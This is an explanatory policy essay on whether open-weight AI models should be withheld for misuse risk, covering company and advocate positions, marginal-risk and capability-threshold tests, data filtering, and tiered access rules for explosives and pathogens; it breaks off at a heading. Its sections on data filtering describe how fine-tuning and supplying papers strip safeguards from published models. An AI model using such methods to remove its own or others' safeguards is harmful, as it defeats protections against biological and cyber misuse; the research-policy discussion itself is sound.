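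The prediction about models is hard to disprove. It would be wrong only if the attackers used a closed model with good safeguards, and after a successful attack many people would say the safeguards had been poor. A real test would require someone to rate the main closed models' safeguards before an attack. The prediction also isn't specific to open models. An attack planned with a weakly protected hosted chatbot would also confirm it, and the known killers whose chatbots investigators have named used ChatGPT.

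Casper speaks of credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but gives no probability. He thinks an open model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open models tend to trail closed ones by about six months. That forecast is easy to check, but the existence of such a model would not show that terrorists would use it.

None of the nine predictions appears to have resolved, because they concern the first major attack and no known case qualifies. Juelich (2026), a co-author of the paper, wrote in December in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the terrorist uses of AI she had studied had not reached the mass-casualty threshold that safety experts warn about. The bombing near Delhi's Red Fort killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20, according to McElroy. Those figures fall short of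 50 even if every injury was serious. The 70 or so deaths that Tech Against Terrorism links to AI come from about 30 cases.

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI will bring a single dramatic turning point. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated innovations. That preference is a reason to doubt that many groups will pursue engineered pathogens, but not that they will adopt chatbots, which are cheap and easy to use.

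Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram fit the gradual view. They described using AI since 2023 to make bombs more lethal and to learn from failed attacks, among other things. Improvements like these could add many deaths over several years without any one attack reaching the Belfer threshold, which would leave all nine predictions unresolved.

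## Where advocates of open access draw the line

Many supporters of open AI accept that some people will misuse it, but they differ over what, if anything, developers should withhold for that reason. Their public statements are good evidence of which limits they are willing to defend, but weaker evidence of what they would do, since most come from companies with money at stake.

### OpenAI's launch in 2015

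OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that intended to give its work away. The founders wrote on its website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The word "safely" allows for a limit, but the founders didn't say what would be unsafe to distribute.

*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview that the journalist Steven Levy conducted with OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk thought that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, even if it surpassed human intelligence. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, so he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the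 occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single, vastly more powerful AI that nothing could counteract.

Altman's answer relies on good users outnumbering bad ones. That helps against hacking, because the majority can share warnings and repairs, but numbers alone don't protect anyone from a pandemic virus. Altman also compared open access only with a monopoly. Several companies could instead compete to offer hosted models, which would avoid a single dominant AI without giving a malicious user a copy that nobody else can switch off.

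Scott Alexander, who argued in 2026 that small attacks would give warning of large ones, was much more worried about openness in 2015. In his thought experiment from that year, people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolize atomic weapons, so they design a bomb that anyone can build from Model T car parts and send instructions to every household. If the builder makes any mistake, the bomb usually explodes on the workbench and destroys a hemisphere. Both hemispheres are gone within a week.

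The story resembles Bostrom's later "easy nukes", but Alexander was thinking mainly of accidents. He argued that open research would let the most careless developer decide when to switch on a superhuman AI. He accepted that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, openness would make more sense, because it would stop one owner from gaining too much power. So far, AI has not made the jump he feared, from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month. His objection is therefore weaker for the models released to date than for the ones he had in mind.

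OpenAI did not keep its promise to share everything. In a later statement about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI quoted its co-founder Ilya Sutskever telling Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. The same statement describes a free hosted service with hundreds of millions of daily users as broad access, which reflects the company's shift from democratizing the development of AI to democratizing its use.

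### Regulating use instead of models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, would restrict what people do with models rather than the models themselves. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and considered licensing their development. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

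Howard's rule is "Regulate usage, not development". Anyone could train and share a model, and the law would apply when someone used it to do harm or built it into a high-risk system, for example in medicine. He argues that a model is only a mathematical function, so it can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool such as a pen, a computer or an AI model will never cause harm, and the law doesn't usually punish toolmakers for what their customers do.

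He would also make dangerous equipment harder to misuse. People who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would require an audit first. He reasons that if an AI can work out how to misuse a piece of equipment, defenders can use AI to find the same weakness. His example is a benchtop DNA printer that someone could use to make a pathogen. He admits that securing every such printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

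Howard's other reason is the concentration of power. Under licensing, he expects a few companies to have the full models while everyone else gets a restricted service. Rivals, governments and criminals would then try to steal the weights or spend about $100 million training their own. He fears that the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

Liability is a good way to make a hospital or a bank careful, but it does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Howard's proposal relies on secure equipment and other people's defensive work to stop such a person. Both take time, and finding a weakness in a DNA printer doesn't fix the printers already in laboratories. His worry about power is a stronger argument against licensing all advanced models than against withholding a few, though it would still apply if those few were the most powerful.

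### Meta adds a condition

Meta became the best-known large company to publish its models partly because it was behind. According to GZERO Media, Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, proposed opening its language model LLaMA when OpenAI's ChatGPT was getting all the attention. Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might exploit the model and that regulators might object. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was under pressure to attract talent, publicity and investors, and he agreed with LeCun. A company that feels left behind has these reasons to open its models, but they don't commit it to opening a much stronger one later.

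In July 2025 Zuckerberg published his plans for "personal superintelligence" and wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks such advanced AI would bring. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, called this a shift and a possible sign that Meta would pull back from openness. The statement implies that Meta would keep some models closed, but the quoted words don't identify a dangerous capability or a test for finding one. They also leave the choice to Meta, which might have commercial reasons to keep a leading model closed.

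### The letter of July 2026

A year later, Meta signed the main public statement in favour of open weights, an open letter that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared on 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 as the trigger. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, writes that the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. The letter opposed such restrictions. Dozens of companies signed at first, and Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

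The letter published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about economics. The signatories argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they reject prohibition as the answer to those risks.

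Their safety argument is mainly about hacking. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and practise responding to them. The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The Hugging Face investigation offers some support for this, since filters on hosted models hindered the defenders. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that security researchers had made similar complaints about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

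The letter doesn't name any capability that should stay closed, and it doesn't mention biology, so the signatories never apply their argument to the field where defence is probably slowest. The letter therefore can't support the release of a model that could help start a pandemic, but its silence doesn't show that all 235 companies would publish one. They were opposing a ban on a whole category of models, and a short letter with that many signatories tends to leave out whatever they might disagree about.

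The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". "Premature" implies that a restriction could be justified later, but the signatories don't say what would justify it. "Demonstrated" is ambiguous. If a laboratory trial or a pre-release test can demonstrate harm, the signatories are close to Anthropic's position. If the harm has to happen first, thousands of people might download the model before it is restricted. The same sentence recommends evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, so the signatories may have meant to include test results.

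A limit on only the most capable models would preserve many of the economic benefits. The signatories recommend keeping "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and running smaller, specialized models for everything else. A hospital that uses an open model to summarize records doesn't need one that can design a virus. The cyber defence argument is harder to reconcile with such a limit, because it depends on defenders having models about as good as the attackers'.

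Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members want regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* quotes Nvidia as writing that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". That is true, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed. But that is no answer to the critics' narrower point that a developer can do much less about misuse once anyone can download the weights.

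### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. In his reply of 27 July, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

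His first concern, ahead of misuse, is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes its weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. To counter it, he proposes keeping powerful chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

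Amodei draws the line on misuse at dangerous capability, whether a model is open or closed. Under his proposal, governments would require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He doesn't define "sufficiently capable" or say what a developer would have to do if its model failed. The obvious step would be to keep the weights private, although he thinks new training methods might make open models safer.

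He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work. If one country stayed out, a developer there could publish a dangerous model and people everywhere could download it. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they would endanger it too. Howard's proposal depends much less on such an agreement, since a country can secure its own laboratories whatever other countries do.

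The same test would probably lead to stricter treatment of open models. Suppose an open model and a hosted one both give novices substantial help with making a virus. The host could filter requests and vet users, and might then be allowed to sell access. The open model's developer couldn't rely on either measure after publishing the weights. The difference would follow from how much control each developer keeps, but it would also help companies that sell hosted models.

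### Who gains from each position

Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to protect its business from cheaper competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. White House adviser David Sacks and others warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

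His opposition to the ban is decent evidence for that answer, because the ban would have kept many of his customers from using low-priced Chinese rivals. The Decoder adds that he has been consistent, since his warnings about Anthropic's own models helped bring about American restrictions on them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) gives a less flattering account, in which export controls took two of the company's models offline for nearly three weeks after it disputed the seriousness of a security flaw. His proposals on chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He has a security reason for each, so their commercial benefit doesn't show that he is insincere, but it does mean that he gave up less by opposing the ban than it might seem.

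Nvidia, which sells the chips, has an interest, and so do other signatories. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, would pay less for them, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Forlini suspects that OpenAI mainly fears the government deciding which models a company can offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

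OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret because the company sells mostly closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The headline goes further than what OpenAI told the reporter. A spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and called open source part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that the company had not spelled out. Even after OpenAI signed, The Decoder wrote that the company was reportedly lobbying against open weights.

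Some supporters of open models have no product to sell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. He was talking about research in general, so his point would be a much weaker argument against withholding one model with a specific dangerous capability.

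These interests are a reason to give more weight to laboratory trials and capability tests than to either side's confidence, but they do not settle whether biology favours attackers.

### The letter on synthetic DNA

Seven weeks before the letter on open weights, many of the same companies' leaders had signed one about biological weapons. Scholars at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, co-organized that letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. Makers of DNA-synthesis machines would have similar duties. The companies would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check.

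Altman and Amodei signed the letter, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on it in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, under a headline that described them as warning Congress that AI makes bioweapons too easy to create. The letter is more cautious. The signatories call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and see "a real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers. They add that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

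OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta signed the July letter, as did the start-up investor Y Combinator, the open-model research group EleutherAI and Interconnects AI, a publication about open models. People from all seven had signed the June letter in a personal capacity. Anthropic is represented only on the June letter and Nvidia only on the July one.

A person can consistently sign both letters, since neither calls for developers to withhold a model. The June letter doesn't discuss open weights. Its barrier would apply when a person tries to turn information into a virus, much like the one Howard suggested for DNA printers.

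The June letter is still useful evidence about the silence in July. Senior people at several organizations that signed in July had recently accepted publicly that AI might make biological weapons easier to obtain. They also supported a legal requirement to screen DNA orders, without waiting for an AI-assisted biological attack to happen first. But this was relatively easy to support, because screening is well understood and many of the largest DNA suppliers already do it voluntarily. Their support doesn't show that they would accept a limit on their own models.

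### The positions compared

One way to compare these positions is to apply each to a hypothetical open-weight model that, according to tests, could help novices make a pandemic virus.

| Where the line falls | Statement | Main ground | What would happen to the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On use, never on the tool | Howard, 2023 | Models do nothing until someone uses them, and restrictions concentrate power | Its developer could publish it, while others secured laboratories and DNA printers |
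| On demonstrated harm | Letter on Microsoft's website, July 2026 | Competition and cyber defence | Unclear, because the signatories don't say whether a test result is enough |
| On a capability threshold | Amodei's reply for Anthropic, July 2026 | Nobody can withdraw published weights, and biology may favour attackers | Mandatory tests would identify it, and its developer would probably have to withhold the weights |
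| On the domain | Letter published by FAI, June 2026 | DNA orders are a point where a bad actor could cause outsized harm | No rule for the model, but suppliers would screen the DNA |
| Nowhere stated | OpenAI's founders, 2015 | Broad distribution, as far as "possible safely" | Unknown |
| Nowhere stated | Zuckerberg, 2025 | Risks from superintelligence | Unknown |
| Nowhere stated | OpenAI's spokesperson, July 2026 | Access within a national framework | Unknown |

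OpenAI has been more specific in practice than in its statements. Before releasing gpt-oss, it ran a worst-case test of the model against a capability threshold, although OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it.

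## Whether benign and dangerous capabilities can be separated

Howard's rule is to regulate what people do with a model, not the model itself. This works well for crimes that someone notices, that punishment deters, and whose victims can recover. Suppose a gang uses an open model to send scam emails to 10,000 people. Spam filters catch many of the messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. Banks hear from the first hundred victims, the police arrest the gang, and a court orders repayment. Restricting the model would add little protection and burden everyone who uses it to write ordinary emails.

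The rule works badly for a pandemic virus. Arresting someone the day after they release the virus may spare nobody, because it spreads by itself, whereas arresting the gang after its first hundred victims may spare the other 9,900 people. Courts cannot compensate the dead, and the threat of prison may not deter the attacker.

Howard's approach is stronger if it covers uses that come before an attack, such as ordering synthetic DNA. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advised officials to ask whether they could deal with each risk better in the "downstream pathways" that lead to harm than by restricting weights. Suppose DNA screening stops 90 per cent of attempts, and an independent check on laboratory equipment stops 90 per cent of the rest. One attempt in 100 then gets through. That might be good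 enough if attempts are rare, but such checks work only if the attacker needs something that somebody else controls. A hacker often needs only a computer and an internet connection, so there are fewer places to put a check.

### Measuring what a release adds

Another approach is to judge each model by its marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure with six steps, which they adapted from computer security:

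1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models or older technology.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of the two cases Kapoor and colleagues worked through was the use of AI to find flaws in software. Attackers already had free automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk low, on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but the jumps in AI hacking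 ability in 2026 make it much less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues' other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long faked such images with Photoshop, but an open image model lets someone with no editing skill produce pictures of a particular person on a laptop. They judged this marginal risk considerable and saw no easy defence, since perpetrators can share the images through anonymous or encrypted channels. Assessing marginal risk can therefore give reasons against openness as well as for it.

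Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps for assessing misuse risk to seven published analyses and found six incomplete. The one on biosecurity, for example, offered no evidence that open models added to the existing risk. They stress that an incomplete analysis may still be right. Missing evidence also doesn't show that the added risk is small, and in early 2024 hardly anyone had tried to measure it.

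The procedure isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it includes no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risk and leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The NTIA used marginal risk in its July 2024 advice to the president, and counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open models than for comparable closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from less capable AI models. It also had to come from future open models, beyond those already available for download. The agency considered this last condition most relevant to proposals to restrict weights, because a restriction can do little about models that people already have.

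On that basis, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor specific risks and set a threshold for each at which officials would consider acting. It acknowledged that waiting for evidence has a serious weakness, because proof of danger might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. As a partial solution, it proposed testing the leading closed models to see what open models would soon be able to do. The government would then have a "policymaking runway" of some months before open models caught up.

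### Ten acceptable releases

Measuring each release against the models already available lets the total risk keep growing, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose the risk starts at 100 units, each new model adds 10 per cent to the existing risk, and regulators approve any release that adds less than 15 per cent. They would approve every model, and after eight releases the risk would be about 214 units.

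| Release | Risk before | Added by this release | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 11 | 121 |
| 5 | 146 | 15 | 161 |
| 10 | 236 | 24 | 259 |

All ten models pass, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. The tenth adds more than twice as much risk as the first, yet still counts as a 10 per cent increase. If regulators had measured every release against the original 100 units, they would have stopped the second model.

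Someone who favours the marginal test could reply that it correctly describes what each decision can change. Blocking the tenth release would keep the risk at 236 units but wouldn't bring it back to 100, and the public would lose any benefits of the tenth model. This is why one refusal late in the series achieves little. But regulators could have made the same argument at each of the ten decisions, so it doesn't establish that the whole series was acceptable.

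The risk doesn't have to compound. If each release raises the risk by 10 per cent and better defences then cut it by 10 per cent, the risk after ten releases is about 10 per cent lower than at the start (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per release). Compounding is therefore most worrying in fields where defence is slow, such as protection against new diseases.

Assessments of marginal risk can also mislead when several developers are about to publish. If three companies have equally dangerous models ready, each can argue that the other two will release theirs anyway, so its own model adds almost no risk. All three then publish a capability that might have stayed private if they had agreed to wait.

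The NTIA rejected the simplest version of this reasoning, writing that marginal analysis does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed what they should release. These reviews would address the problem of each release raising the baseline for the next if reviewers compared the total increase with a fixed starting point and someone had the authority to act on their findings.

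### Fixed thresholds and who sets them

A capability threshold is a level of ability above which a developer would not publish a model's weights, whatever other developers had already released. This avoids a baseline that moves as others release models, but if an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another one gives up its benefits for very little safety.

So far, the companies that build the models have mostly set their own thresholds, and there is no agreed alternative. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It listed practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk among the things researchers still need to develop. Tse and colleagues write that nobody had yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight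 models. They suggest that developers publish models in a green zone, limit or stage access to those in a yellow zone, and suspend release of those in a red zone.

A model's size is a poor guide to its danger, though it is easy to measure and governments could use it as a threshold. A 2023 US executive order covered models with at least "tens of billions" of parameters. Within months, according to the NTIA, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on a number of tests. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

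Testing what a model can do is relevant, but many of the skills that matter are general. Vaccine makers and attackers may both need to grow a virus in cells and work out why the cells keep dying. A model that can diagnose the problem for one can diagnose it for the other, so a score for laboratory troubleshooting measures how much of the skill a model has but cannot separate benign skills from dangerous ones. The vaccine maker differs from the attacker in identity and purpose, which a test of the model cannot check. Someone who controls access can try to check them, perhaps under a licensing scheme.

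A threshold for releasing weights doesn't have to deprive vaccine makers of the skill, since they could use a hosted version. Laboratories would lose access if they can't send their data to an outside company, can't afford the service, or work in countries where the host doesn't offer it. These losses are real, but much smaller than if nobody could use the model.

### When a measurement error is permanent

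Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 50 points on some test, and measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a model scores 45 and nothing else is known about it, there is about a 16 per cent chance that its true ability is above 50. A developer can correct such a mistake if it only hosts the model, but not after publishing the weights. If developers published ten models with scores of 45 and independent errors, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that at least one was dangerous.

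Publishing only models that score 40 or less would cut the chance of a mistake to about 2 per cent for each model at that limit, and the chance of at least one mistake among ten such models to about 21 per cent. But most of the additional models kept private under this stricter limit would have been safe to publish, since about five in six of those that scored 45 would have been below the line.

The bell curve also understates the risk from open models, because testers are more likely to miss a capability than to report one that isn't there. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it with further training, which should reduce this error. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, since more people can modify it and nobody can supervise how they use it. These are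 good reasons for a margin of safety, but its size should depend on how much harm one mistaken release could do and how much good the withheld models would have done.

### Removing a field of knowledge from training

Developers could try to separate the capabilities by never teaching a model the dangerous ones. The most thorough public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the data for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for others.

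The filter worked in two stages. A program flagged documents that contained enough blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", and passed the rest, about 90 per cent. A small AI classifier could then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

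To measure the result, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. In the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately.

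On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance, with no visible loss of knowledge outside biology. After the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, the models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed after less than a tenth as much further training. Even training on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid the best of these safeguards, but it did not have this effect on the filtered models.

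This is the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working after an open model is published. Bengio and colleagues call filtering training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. Filtering still only raises the resources an attacker needs. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, but nobody knows how much material an attacker would have to collect.

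The clearest limit of filtering appeared in an "open-book" test. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, using facts they had not learned. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics mostly prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

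O'Brien and colleagues respond that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it without AI. The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, because AI did not help in the one set of tasks where everyone started with the relevant paper. But the argument is weaker for a model that can explain a paper to a beginner or adapt its method to a different laboratory, and later models do this much better than the small ones O'Brien and colleagues tested. Their unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent on the original, easily gamed test, so it had relatively little dangerous knowledge for the filter to remove.

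Filtering had no visible side effects, but the researchers checked whether the models kept useful biology by testing them on high-school and college questions. They left out virology because it overlapped too much with the dangerous material, so they didn't measure what a vaccine researcher would lose. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole scientific domain than when it removes a niche topic. If so, more durable filtering also removes more harmless knowledge. Results also depend on how developers filter. Filtering did little for gpt-oss, and companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to work out why.

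### The same method for hacking

Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering could separate attack from defence in computing, and there are good reasons to doubt that it could. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. It has done much less to prevent general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Hacking relies on precise, uncommon facts, such as how a particular attack works, but it also relies on understanding code, which a model can learn from millions of ordinary programs. If a developer filtered out all of those programs, the model would not be able to program.

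Filtering out only published attacks would leave the model able to read a program and notice a mistake in it. A user could then supply the missing facts from public descriptions of known flaws, as in the open-book test. The filter would also hurt defenders, who often need to build a working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious or a repair has worked.

A head start of a few months helps people who repair software far more than people who develop vaccines, so hacking and biology may need different policies. For hacking, where benign and dangerous skills overlap, giving defenders access first may work better than filtering content. Filtering may suit biology, where dangerous knowledge is more distinct.

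### Whether democratization can have exceptions

If democratization means that everyone should have access to every capability, any exception contradicts it. But people can also value openness because they want everyone to have an equal say in what developers share, which is closer to what Seger and colleagues call democratizing governance. A public that votes to keep help with pandemic viruses off the internet is exercising that say, so the exception is consistent with the value. Most democracies likewise combine equal votes with bans on owning certain things.

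The principle that everyone should have an equal say can even count against openness. A developer that publishes a dangerous model makes a choice for people who never use AI but could catch a virus made with its help, and no later vote can reverse that choice. A company that decides alone to withhold the model can be acting just as undemocratically, but voters or their representatives can still overturn its decision.

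Kapoor and colleagues make a good case for openness. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say and do for everyone, whereas other people can set different limits on an open model. This matters a great deal for politics, religion or humour, where communities reasonably disagree and can live by different rules. The argument is less persuasive for pandemics, because one community's decision to allow help with viruses would endanger all the others. This is a principled reason for an exception when the harm would spread far beyond the people who chose to accept the risk.

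Howard's objection is that any exception to open access leaves someone with a capability that everyone else lacks. If a company withholds a model's weights, its own staff still have the model, and governments may demand access too. How serious this is depends on how general the withheld capability is. Exclusive access to detailed virology would give a company little power over its rivals or over voters, but exclusive access to a system that could break into most of the world's computers, or do most scientific research, would give it a great deal. The objection is therefore much stronger against withholding the most capable general models than against withholding one narrow skill.

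Filtering can avoid some of this inequality, because nobody, including the developer, can get the missing knowledge from a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that a host could let trusted users connect such a model to a database of dual-use biology. That would help vaccine researchers, but it would again create a privileged group and raise the question of who chooses its members.

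The public currently has very little say. The NTIA asked for comments before writing its advice and received 332, but officials made the recommendations, and people outside the United States could not vote for the government that appointed them. Companies that set their own thresholds don't have to ask anyone. An exception made this way may still prevent a catastrophe, but its supporters can't claim that the people who lost access agreed to it.

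The public would also need a way to end an exception. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds for open models might rise over time as people work together on safety, so a capability too dangerous to publish before a vaccine exists might be acceptable afterwards. The organizations that had kept access would have little reason to propose the change, so people without access would need the right to demand a review and enough information about the withheld model to argue their case.

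## How public access to explosives, pathogens and drugs is tiered

Governments already make exceptions like this for physical goods. In most countries an adult can buy aspirin freely, needs a prescription for morphine and cannot legally buy heroin. Access under such rules depends on how dangerous something is, what people need it for and, in stricter cases, who they are. Some of these rules are decades old, and researchers have measured the effects of a few.

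### Explosives precursors in the European Union

An explosives precursor is a chemical that can be made into an explosive. Many are useful in homes, gardens and workshops, so the European Union restricts them to different degrees. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bases the treatment of each chemical on how serious the threat is, how much the chemical is traded, and whether a weaker version would still do its legitimate job while being much less useful for a bomb. The resulting tiers have applied since February 2021.

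| Chemical | What a member of the public may do | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Buy it freely | Nothing under this regulation |
| Listed for reporting only, or a weak version of a restricted chemical | Buy it without a licence | Report suspicious purchases |
| Stronger version of certain restricted chemicals | Buy it with a licence, in countries that issue them | Check identity and licence, record the sale, report suspicious purchases |
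| Strongest versions, and chemicals with no legitimate public use at restricted strength | Nothing, since the public may not buy, own or use them | Sell only to verified professionals and traders |

EU countries don't have to offer licences. Those that do must consider whether the applicant has a real need, whether a weaker product would work, how the applicant will store the chemical, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. A licence lasts at most three years. The authority can suspend or revoke it if the holder no longer meets the conditions, and the holder can appeal.

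Farmers and other professionals don't need a licence, but they have to show identification and state their business and how they will use the chemical. The seller must then judge whether that use fits the business. Each check is valid for a year unless the customer's purchases change significantly.

Sellers keep these records for 18 months because someone may build a bomb long after buying the ingredients. They must report a suspicious purchase within 24 hours, such as one by a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for or insists on paying a large sum in cash. They may refuse the sale but don't have to. Online marketplaces have the same duty to report but don't have to check each buyer's licence.

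### Pathogens in American laboratories

The United States does not allow the general public access to the most dangerous pathogens. Its select agent programme, which the health and agriculture departments run together, covers several dozen pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them, and everyone who needs access must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches its databases for anything that legally disqualifies them, such as a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts up to three years. For Tier 1 agents, which pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and continue to monitor them for warning signs.

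Laboratories log their holdings, their transfers and everyone who enters, and they must report any theft, loss or release. The government can withdraw a person's approval or suspend a laboratory's registration.

These checks are better at keeping outsiders away than at finding dangerous insiders. Congress introduced them in 2002, after the anthrax letters. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, needed anthrax for his research, so he would have passed a check on whether he needed access.

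Enforcement also has gaps. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the Defense Department for years shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and other countries, and that authorities discovered unlicensed laboratories only by accident. Border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often the system works.

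### Drugs and the chemicals used to make them

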